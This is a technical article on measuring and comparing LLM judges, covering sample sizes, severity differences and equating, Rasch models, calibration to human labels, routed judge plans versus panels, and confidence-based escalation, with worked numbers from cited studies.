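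Because LLM judges are cheaper, the test gives them an allowance of 20 points against experts and 10 against crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the judge and an expert match the other experts equally well 60 times, the expert does better 23 times and the judge does better 17 times. The judge is at least as good on 77 items and the expert on 83. This 6-point gap is far enough below the 20-point allowance to count as a win for the judge if the results for the other experts are similar. So a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts it replaces.

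Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. An evaluator who treated images of skin lesions as one domain would miss that every model they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features.

For ranking judges, Calderon and colleagues propose the average probability that a judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. Its rankings usually agreed with those from older measures, but not on summaries, where Mistral 7B had the highest probability, 0.62, despite a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. GPT-4o had a probability of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to an imbalance in the scores. An evaluator should investigate such a reversal before using either measure to pick a judge.

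*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. The test replaces one human label per item with the LLM's label and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt for the dataset. Part of that increase may be luck, because choosing among up to five prompts on the same items gives each judge several chances to pass. Results varied greatly by dataset, with every judge passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness.

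About 100 items were often enough for this test, far fewer than the 620 calculated above, because it only has to show whether a judge is an acceptable substitute for a person. Two judges can both pass and still differ by 5 points.

### Disagreement among experts

Expert disagreement limits how accurately any labelled set can measure a judge's performance. If experts are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a perfect judge will appear to be 90% accurate. Judges with true accuracies of 90% and 85% will score 82% and 78% if their errors are unrelated to the experts'. This shrinks the difference between them from 5 points to 4 and raises the number of items needed to tell them apart from 620 to about 970.

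If both verdicts are equally common and the experts are equally accurate and err independently, the number of items needed is proportional to 1/κ, where κ is the experts' kappa with each other. Experts who are right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.64, which raises a requirement of 620 items to about 970.

Having three experts label each item and taking the majority would reduce the number of items needed to about 700, but would take about 2,100 labels. Comparing judges takes fewer labels if the evaluator uses more items and collects one label for each. The evaluator still needs several labels on some items to measure how much the experts disagree.

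The results of Omar and colleagues' test mean little when human experts barely agree with each other. In their simulations, a judge answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They recommend running the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Simple rules for small labelled sets

More complex rules need more labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) studied this for panels of up to seven judges in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. Seven judges who each choose between two answers can produce 128 patterns of votes. A full table estimates the right verdict for every pattern, so it can capture cases where, for example, two judges are wrong whenever they agree against a third. Simpler methods average the votes or give each judge a weight.

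Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on four benchmarks, using 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The full table did much better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a combination of six judges. Its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the labels increased to cover every pattern. So complex interactions can be worth learning, but the real benchmarks showed little sign of them.

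The same trade-off applies to routing tables. Dividing ten domains into three levels of difficulty creates 30 cells. At 620 items per cell, the evaluator would need 18,600 items to detect 5-point differences in every cell. It is usually better to start with one default judge and add an exception only where the evidence is strong. A rule that uses one judge for everything except mathematics requires testing only one difference between judges. If q is 20%, confirming a 12-point difference, like the one in mathematics on RewardBench 2, takes only about 100 items.

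Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to propose candidates, half to fit them and a quarter to choose among them. Doubling the number of candidates from 21 to 42 raises their bound on the selection error by about 11%, while halving the labels for the final choice raises it by 41%. The evaluator can also vary the number of labels by domain. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings where LLM ratings predict them less well. To check the routes, the evaluator can rebuild the table on different random halves of the labelled set. A route that changes from one half to the other has little support.

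### Retesting

An evaluator can test a new version of a judge on the existing labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Gemma version reordered the proposals, scoring weak ones lower and strong ones higher. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Upgrading the judge replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than repeated scoring by the same version replaced.

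Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. If the scores no longer separate good work from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use the new version. If the order has changed, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old version. If the scores have only moved up or down, a simple adjustment is enough.

But a small check can underestimate a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal met the selection threshold for 12.5% of the 48 test proposals, but for 33% of a larger pool. Half of the test proposals were chosen as clean or flawed, which probably made them easier to agree on. The check should also cover every domain in the table, because the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

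Failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared neighbouring sizes or releases of two model families and found a statistically significant accuracy difference in only two of 18 tests. MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and detecting a difference that small takes about 3,200 items when q is 20%.

Accuracy can also fall when the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how changes in users, policies or the mix of cases can reduce a judge's agreement with humans. Revising the prompt can restore that agreement, but may also cause errors on cases the judge used to handle well. The old labels aren't enough here, so experts have to label some of the new items.

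Monitoring should be separate for each domain. In *Who Drifted*, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did. Checking more often also requires a statistical test suited to repeated use. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs where nothing had changed.

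Fresh labels on new systems matter most when developers use a similar judge to improve those systems. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by reordering every search system's results with the LLM judge's own relevance labels. Among the top 60 systems, the tau correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five, it became negative (−0.40).

*Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants*, a proposal from PayPal, sets specific standards for approving a judge, in addition to its quarterly rechecks. The judge grades the difficulty of coding sessions, and a router uses the grades to choose a model. Before anyone relies on the judge, people label at least 300 sessions from all task types. The labellers' kappa with each other must be at least 0.6, and the judge's agreement with them must be at least 0.7.

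A sample of 300 sessions is reasonable for approving a single judge. At 70% agreement, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a judge would need to score about 74% to show convincingly that it meets the minimum. The same sample would be too small for choosing between judges by domain. If q is 20%, 300 items can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points overall, but only about 15 points within each task type if they are split among five types. The proposal also requires at least 30 tasks for each combination of task type and difficulty when it compares the models that do the work. If q is 20% for two judges, 30 items could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points, the largest possible at that q. The proposal does guard against overconfidence by requiring confidence intervals and keeping the existing model wherever the evidence is incomplete.

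A team choosing between two pass/fail judges could get more from the same 300 labels by running both judges on 1,500 items and asking experts to label only the 300 or so where the judges disagree. The team could then detect a difference between the judges as small as about 3 points overall, or 7 points in each of five equally common domains, before allowing for disagreement among the experts.

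## Can scores from different judges be compared?

Scores from different judges may not be comparable, even if a router picks the most accurate judge for each domain. Two judges can be equally good at telling strong answers from weak ones, yet one gives 0.75 to an answer that the other gives 0.63. Judges can differ in severity, the tendency to score higher or lower than other judges on answers of equal quality. If each domain has its own judge, a difference in scores between domains may only reflect the judges' different severity.

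Two judges' scores can correlate highly even if one judge consistently scores higher, because correlation ignores a constant shift. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges scored graphs of causes and effects that models had produced from academic papers. On 595 evaluations, the scores of DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.895, but their averages differed by 0.122. That difference is larger than the 0.103 gap between the first and eighth of the ten models in the main results. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which judge scored higher.

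LLM judges' average scores can differ much more than those of trained people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 student essays for a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

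### When severity changes the result

Suppose systems X and Y both have a true quality of 0.70 in law and in medicine. The law judge scores 0.05 too high and the medicine judge 0.07 too low. X gets mostly legal questions and Y mostly medical ones.

| | Law score | Medicine score | Share of law items | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.75 | 0.63 | 80% | 0.726 |
| System Y | 0.75 | 0.63 | 20% | 0.654 |

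X appears to lead by 0.072, although the systems are equally good.

The error cancels if both systems answer the same items, one judge scores both answers to each item, and each judge's severity is a constant shift. If q is the true quality of an answer to item i and b is the judge's shift, the difference between the two scores is

[q(X, i) + b] − [q(Y, i) + b] = q(X, i) − q(Y, i)

The shift drops out of every item, so it doesn't matter that different items have different judges.

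Judges often differ by more than a constant shift in severity, because some spread their scores more widely than others. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and one another's answers on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. Qwen 2.5 7B's average scores for the five systems spanned 0.15 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's spanned 2.69. If a router sent one domain to Qwen, that domain would have almost no influence on the overall ranking.

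A judge that compresses score differences can reverse the overall result, even when both systems answer the same items. Suppose system X beats system Y by 0.10 in law but trails by 0.08 in medicine, and the domains have equal weight, so X leads by 0.01 overall. If the law judge halves every difference, Y appears to lead by 0.015.

With live traffic, different systems usually get different questions, as in the first example. The evaluator can compare the systems within each domain, then apply the same domain weights to both. X and Y match each other's scores in both law and medicine, so they tie under any shared weighting. This method works if the systems get equally difficult questions within each domain. Assigning users to systems at random makes that likely.

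Reweighting doesn't help when a router chooses judges based on the answers and sends two systems' answers to the same question to different judges. Anyone who can influence which judge scores their answer also has an incentive to seek the more lenient one.

It also doesn't help with comparisons between domains. A developer who saw X's scores of 0.75 and 0.63 might spend months improving its medical answers, even though the gap comes entirely from the judges.

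Changes to the roster of judges cause the same problem over time. In Sunkavalli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a school made that upgrade between one year and the next, its students' writing would appear to get much worse even if it was just as good.

### Anchor items and equating

Educational testers have long had this problem with different versions of an exam. *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025) gives the example of an average that rises from 27 to 30 out of 40 when the questions change. The new questions may be easier, the new students may be better, or both may be true. Equating converts scores from one version to the scale of another. One common design, listed among several in *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026), gives both groups the same extra "anchor" test.

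For LLM judges, the anchors are a fixed set of answers that every judge scores. Because the answers are the same, any systematic difference in scores comes from the judges. The evaluator can then convert the scores in three main ways:

- Mean equating adds a constant, so that the judge's average on the anchors matches the reference average.
- Linear equating also stretches or compresses the scores, so that their spread matches.
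- Equipercentile equating matches ranks, so a score that beats 80% of the judge's anchor scores becomes the score that beats 80% of the reference scores.

Suppose the reference scores on the anchors average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a judge's scores average 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Mean equating turns the judge's 0.68 into 0.75. Linear equating turns it into 0.80, because 0.68 is one standard deviation above the judge's average.

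In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) chose 32 anchors from recorded conversations that the speakers had rated. They fitted a linear conversion for each judge, then applied it to 200 new conversations between callers and human or AI agents. This reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions by a factor of roughly 3 to 10, depending on the quality scored and the fitting method.

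The conversion put the judges' scores on a similar scale, but it didn't make the judges better at judging. A linear conversion with a positive slope never changes the order in which a judge ranks answers. On the new conversations, most judges picked the better agent no more often than a rule that always chose the shorter conversation.

The number of anchors needed depends on how much the gap between two judges varies from item to item. In Saklad and colleagues' comparison, the gap averaged 0.122 with a standard deviation of 0.090. The margin of error on the average gap would be about 0.04 with 20 anchors and about 0.02 with 80. With 20 anchors, a shift of 0.122 would therefore be easy to detect, but the corrected scores couldn't separate systems that differ by 0.02.

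The anchors also have to resemble the items the judge will score, because a judge's severity can change with the material and the scoring format. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge of the Portuguese essays, but its scores for the English ones averaged 19% of the range below the trained raters' scores. Sunkavalli also found that asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. In Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on a test of mental-health support.

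Topic alone may matter less than the choice of judge. Across the eight essay topics in the Brazilian exam, judges' relative severity typically varied by about 16 points, compared with 64 points between judges. But all eight topics shared one rubric, and law and medicine would probably need different rubrics.

A router's anchor set should include items from every domain, with that domain's grading instructions, because the gap between two judges can vary by domain. If the law judge scores 0.12 higher than the medicine judge on legal anchors but only 0.02 higher on medical ones, no single correction fits both domains, and the anchors alone can't show which judge has changed its standard.

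### Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of answers and the severity of judges together. For an answer of quality θ, a judge of severity ρ and a criterion of difficulty δ, the model is

log[P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

where τₖ is the difficulty of moving from score k to the next. Suppose an answer has an equal chance of getting a 3 or a 4 from one judge. From a judge whose severity is higher by 1, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall from 1 to 0.37, so when the score is one of those two, it is a 4 about 27% of the time. Unlike a constant shift, the model never predicts a score above the top of the scale.

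A Rasch model can compare judges who haven't all scored the same items, as long as overlapping items link them. If A and B both score some items, and B and C both score others, the model can compare A with C. But a router that gives each domain one judge creates no such overlap. Low medical scores could then come from a severe judge or from poor answers, with no way to tell which from the data. According to *Subset detection = Yes*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps, infinitely many sets of estimates fit such data equally well. Using the raw scores doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that all judges are equally severe. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters score the same linking set if most items can have only one rating.

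The basic model also assumes that a judge is equally severe on everything. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested this with nine LLMs that rated social media comments for signs of hate speech, using a scale built from human ratings. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. But when the researchers let each model's severity vary by survey question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant, as were 82 of 126 when they let it vary by the group that a comment targeted. A router's evaluator could add similar adjustments for each judge in each domain, but would need ratings from several judges in every domain.

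*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents related regression models that estimate graders' leniency and systems' quality together. Adding a term for each pairing of grader and system can also show whether a grader favours its own answers. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it still needs testing on real judges.

A model can fit the judges' scores well and still measure something other than what humans value. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the scores of 17 small LLM judges of news summaries and another to those of human raters. The model of the LLM judges distinguished the summaries more reliably than the human one (reliability of 0.95 against 0.86), but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Restricting the comparison to the seven largest judges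 and expert humans raised the correlation to 0.69. Adjusting for differences in severity makes judges comparable with each other, but human labels are needed to show whether their shared scale matches human judgement.

### Calibration to human labels

Evaluators can instead convert each judge's scores directly to a human scale. In Sunkavalli's tests, the judges' typical error on new essays was 191 points. Correcting each judge's average reduced the error to 167 points with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. Linear equating with 100 essays reduced it to 154. The more flexible equipercentile method reduced it only to 178, because it fitted noise in the small sample.

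Most of the error remained after calibration because the judges' scores also differed from the human scores on individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Afterwards it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong, wrongly failing 10% of all essays and wrongly passing 16%.

Other studies suggest simple corrections for small samples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that linear rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, and that showing the judge the same items as examples worked better. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. The linear correction was better overall with 100 labelled items, and the flexible one was better on every measure with 1,500. Jury-on-Demand's developers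 tried a flexible calibration within each dataset, with mixed results.

A judge's calibration may work for one system's answers but fail for another's. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a cheap judge to GPT-5's scores, which stood in for expert labels. The calibration, learned on one system's answers, stayed accurate on average for three others. For a fifth system, which was deliberately unhelpful, it overstated quality by 0.31. They recommend labelling a small sample of each new system's answers and checking whether the calibrated scores have an average error of zero. With routing, the evaluator needs to do this check in each domain, since one judge's calibration can fail while another's holds.

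Human labels don't fully make scores comparable across domains, because lawyers and doctors may have different standards too. Calibration would correct a medical judge that is more permissive than clinicians, but a calibrated 0.70 in medicine would still be 0.70 by the clinicians' standard. To say that a system is better at law than at medicine, the evaluator needs a definition of quality that applies to both, such as the share of answers that a professional could use without changes.

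### Avoiding the conversion

If the aim is only to rank systems, the evaluator can show one judge two systems' answers to the same question and ask which is better. The judge's general tendency to give high or low scores then has no effect. With live traffic, this means running the second system on questions that users sent to the first.

Comparisons can also be biased. When Züfle and colleagues asked judges to compare two long conversations, two of the four judges chose whichever came first about 90% of the time. Win rates also depend on how accurate the judge is. If one system is better on 80% of items, a judge that is right 90% of the time will prefer it on 74% of them, while a judge that is right 70% of the time will prefer it on 62%. A difference between a system's win rates in law and medicine may therefore come from the judges rather than the system.

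Another option is to rotate judges across items, so that lenient and severe judges affect every system equally. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question. When one randomly chosen judge scored everything, the top system differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated runs. Rotating judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls.

Rotating judges works because the choice of judge is unrelated to an item's content, which is why Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues shuffle the items first. Domain routing instead chooses the judge by content. An evaluator can combine the two by rotating several good judges within each domain. This evens out differences in severity among those judges, but scores in law and medicine remain on different scales unless the same judges score both or a set of anchors links them.

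## When does routing beat a single judge or a panel?

In the invented run, sending each item to the best of three judges gave 86% accuracy, against 80% for the best single judge. A panel might do better, since a majority vote would be right 89.5% of the time if the three judges made their mistakes independently. But judges often make the same mistakes. If all three got the same 9% of items wrong and their other mistakes were independent, the vote would be right 87.4% of the time. This would be a small gain over routing and would take three times as many calls.

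Results on Jury-on-Demand and BayesianRouter don't settle whether routing is better than a panel. In most comparisons, Jury-on-Demand beat fixed panels by a small margin or not at all. BayesianRouter, which makes one call per pair, slightly beat a majority vote of four reward models. The most direct comparison is in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, where Zhu and colleagues test their method of combining a small panel with routed specialists.

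### The value of one more judge

The method works with probabilities. Once the verdicts are in, the evaluator estimates the probability p that an answer is correct. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and p² if it isn't, so an estimate of 50% for everything scores 0.25, and lower is better. The value of adding judge j to a set of judges S is the drop in this error:

gain(j | S) = E(S) − E(S ∪ {j})

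Here E(S) is the lowest average squared error achievable from the verdicts of the judges in S. The gain also equals the average squared change in the estimate from adding j's verdict, so a judge whose verdict never changes the estimate has zero gain.

Suppose half the answers are correct and judge A is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. A's verdict moves the estimated probability that an answer is correct to 80% or 20%, and the squared error is 0.16. If a second judge that is also right 80% of the time always agrees with A, the gain from adding it is zero. If its mistakes are independent of A's, the two agree on 68% of items, and their shared verdict is right 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 32%, where the estimate is 50%. The squared error falls to 0.118, a gain of 0.042.

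Accuracy stays at 80% even with the independent judge, because when two equally good judges disagree, the evaluator has no reason to prefer either. But the disagreements show the evaluator which verdicts to doubt.

Zhu and colleagues sort judges into roles by their gain. A copy adds nothing useful to the judges already called, a complement lowers the error across all items, and a specialist lowers it on a particular slice. A judge's role depends on the rest of the panel. Suppose the second judge in the example copies A except on medical items, which make up 10% of the run. Its gain is 0.042 on medical items but about 0.003 overall, so it may be worth calling only on medical items.

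### Building the call plan

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every candidate judge on the labelled set, and declare the slices that matter.
2. Set aside half of the items for the final test. Divide the rest equally between fitting and choosing. For LLMBar, a test of whether judges prefer answers that follow instructions, this gave 209 items for fitting, 209 for choosing and 419 for testing.
3. From the fitting items, build a table that gives the share of correct answers for each pattern of verdicts. A pattern that never occurred gets the overall average.
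4. Starting with no judges, add the one that most reduces the error on the choosing items, after any penalty for cost. Repeat until no judge would reduce it by more than 0.005.
5. Search again within each slice, keeping the judges from step 4. Any judge added here is a specialist for that slice.
6. Rebuild the tables from the fitting and choosing items together, then run the final test once.

A router must identify an item's slice before it calls the specialist. It can use information supplied with the item, a classifier's output, the result of a program check, or disagreement among the judges it has already called, but not the human verdict. The choice of the next judge can therefore depend on earlier verdicts as well as on the item's domain.

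Adding one judge at a time can miss pairs of judges that help only together. Zhu and colleagues searched for such pairs after the procedure had stopped. They found none in ten random splits of LLMBar, but some in three of ten splits of JailbreakBench, a safety test.

### Error and cost

The judges were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, except for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is much larger. The table gives the average squared error over ten random splits of each dataset. Two columns show results for methods that use every judge. One method, which Zhu and colleagues call a flat panel, finds the full pattern of verdicts in a lookup table. The other, stacking, uses regression to fit a weight to each judge.

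| Test | Best single judge | Flat panel | Routed plan | Judges per item in routed plan | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in solutions (GSM8K) | 0.235 | 0.211 | 0.214 | 2.90 | 0.196 |
| Code that may fail hidden tests (MBPP) | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 1.70 | 0.007 |
| Safety (JailbreakBench) | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 2.29 | 0.107 |
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.188 | 3.46 | 0.180 |
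| Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 1.80 | 0.020 |
| Preferences (Arena100K) | 0.232 | 0.246 | 0.232 | 1.00 | 0.229 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 1.70 | 0.054 |

The routed plan's most striking result was on LLMBar, where it reached 73.3% accuracy with 3.46 calls per item, against 66.9% for the flat panel of seven and 68.2% for the best single judge. On Arena100K and SummEval, the procedure kept one judge, and calling all seven as a flat panel increased the error. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, unit tests determined whether the code was correct, so the procedure used the tests and called no LLM judge.

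However, the flat panel is a weak baseline. On LLMBar, its table had 128 possible patterns of verdicts but only 418 labelled items to fill them, so many patterns must have very few items or none. Stacking needs only about one weight per judge, and the companion study of judge panels also found that simple methods usually beat full tables.

A method that calls every judge and weights the verdicts had the lowest squared error in nine of ten settings. The ten include two extra versions of LLMBar in which another judge replaces DeepSeek. Stacking was the best method in seven of the nine, while weighting judges by their estimated reliability did slightly better on GSM8K and MBPP. In the tenth setting, one of the extra versions of LLMBar, the routed plan beat stacking by 0.0001. Some of stacking's leads were also negligible, such as 0.0004 on SummEval. Its lower error didn't always mean more correct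 verdicts. On JailbreakBench, stacking was right 84.5% of the time and the routed plan 85.3%, a difference of about one item in a test set of 149.

The researchers also compared the routed plan with small panels chosen by ordinary measures, such as each judge's accuracy or how little the judges' verdicts correlated. The routed plan had lower error than the best of these panels in five settings, tied in two and had higher error in three. Three of the five wins came on the versions of LLMBar, where the routed plan made about one extra call per item.

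### How much the routes contribute

A routed plan combines a small panel for every item with specialists for some slices. On LLMBar, the small panel may account for most of the gain. At the usual threshold of 0.005, the panel included DeepSeek and Prometheus, a small model trained to judge, in all ten splits. When Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.02, the plan made exactly two calls per item, so it was probably just that pair with no routing. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.4%, and the error fell from 0.188 to 0.183.

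The routes were also unstable. Even the most frequent ones, such as sending ordinary test cases to Gemma 3 12B, appeared in only five or six of the ten splits. Halving the labelled set hardly changed the error on LLMBar, but the new plan and the original had only about a quarter of their routes in common. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the routes that recur in at least half of the splits and collecting more labels before relying on the others.

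The LLMBar slices group test cases by type rather than by subject. One contains ordinary comparisons, and the others contain adversarial ones, where the worse answer has features that tend to mislead judges. The benchmark labels each pair with its type, so a router can look up the slice before calling a judge, but a real user's question has no such label. The result is therefore little help in deciding whether to send legal questions to one judge and medical questions to another.

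JailbreakBench gives a more realistic test, because its slices come from a GPT-4 safety classifier that a router could run on new items. Adding specialists raised the plan's accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3% and the number of calls from 1.90 to 2.29. The improvement is about four items per test set, and no specialist route appeared in half of the splits, so this too is only weak evidence for routing.

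There is better evidence that the procedure avoids using redundant judges. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of DeepSeek to the LLMBar roster, the routed plan didn't change. The method that weights judges by their estimated reliability treated the copies as independent judges, and its error rose from 0.206 to 0.286, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

The same model can act as two distinct judges when given different prompts. Another LLMBar experiment used five models with two prompts each. The routed plan was right 71.4% of the time with 3.64 calls, compared with 61.3% for the best single judge and 68.6% for stacking all ten, although stacking again had lower squared error than routing.

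### Panels and shared mistakes

Panels became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The table gives their agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, on three datasets.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
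|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at a seventh to an eighth of the cost. Its lead over its own best member was much smaller, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better than the panel. GPT-4 scored low on Natural Questions partly because of its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's errors also varied less across the models under test. The differences between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

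Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, makes the case against large panels. He had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. He then measured how strongly the judges' mistakes correlated and converted the result into a number of effective votes:

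effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

A panel of k judges gives k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) effective votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. Nine judges give nine effective votes if φ is 0 and one if φ is 1. On MNLI, the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The average of their votes is about as noisy as the average of two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

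| Test | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli picked the best judge using the same items he scored it on, which inflates the single judge's score. But with 1,000 items per test, luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on SNLI. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy didn't close that gap.

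Agreement among judges can also give false confidence. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.60, compared with 0.44 between the two OpenAI models.

Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still gave only 2.67 effective votes. In the invented run, all the judges were wrong together on 9% of items, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.41, close to the one Kohli measured.

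Verga and colleagues list results for every judge, and their panel beat each of its members on two of the three datasets. Kohli writes that they compared the panel with the average judge, which a panel naturally beats. The two studies can still both be right, because whether a panel beats its best member depends on the members' accuracy as well as the number of effective votes. The panel's three small models were fairly close in accuracy, so voting could cancel some of their separate mistakes. When one judge is much more accurate than the others, as on SNLI, the weaker judges can outvote it.

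### Keeping weak judges

An evaluator can keep weak judges and learn how much to trust each one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows why this can work in principle. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time provides no information. A weak judge's disagreement can also mark an item as uncertain, as in the earlier example with two judges.

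But when Li combined verdicts without a further calibration step, a few good judges were more accurate than many of mixed quality. On JudgeBench, the three best judges, which he chose on separate items, were right 80.3% of the time. All 38 judges were right 73.9% of the time with weights and 70.4% by majority vote. On RewardBench, the five best reached 95.9% and all 104 reached 93.6%.

The ranking reversed after calibration, which adjusts the combined probabilities to match how often each answer proved correct on labelled items. On all four benchmarks, Li found a lower log loss with all judges than with the five best. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. On RewardBench 2, for instance, the loss was 0.006 with all judges and 0.013 with the five best.

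These calibrated losses look too low. A wrong verdict gives the right answer a probability of at most 50%, so it adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the total. An average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench therefore means that at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong, compared with about 26% before calibration. Calibration mainly rescales confidence and shouldn't correct that many verdicts. This could happen if the better answer carried the same label almost every time, because the calibration step could then predict the label while nearly ignoring the judges. Without an explanation for the drop, the comparison is weak evidence for keeping every judge. Zhu and colleagues' stacking results support the general idea better, at least when calls are cheap and the evaluator needs good probabilities.

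### Escalating uncertain items

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to a cascade of judges. The evaluator picks a level of agreement with people, such as 90%, and the system guarantees at least that level on the items it judges. Each item goes first to a cheap judge. If that judge's confidence is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the item stays unjudged.

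The procedure sets the thresholds using a labelled set, which had 500 items in the main experiment. It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it in steps. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement with people, allowing for luck in the sample, and it stops before the limit exceeds 10%. For example, if the judge is confident about 100 items and disagrees with people on five of them, the upper limit is about 9% and the procedure accepts the threshold. With six disagreements, the limit would be just above 10% and the procedure would reject it. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose, so the evaluator sets the acceptable chance of this in advance, such as one in ten.

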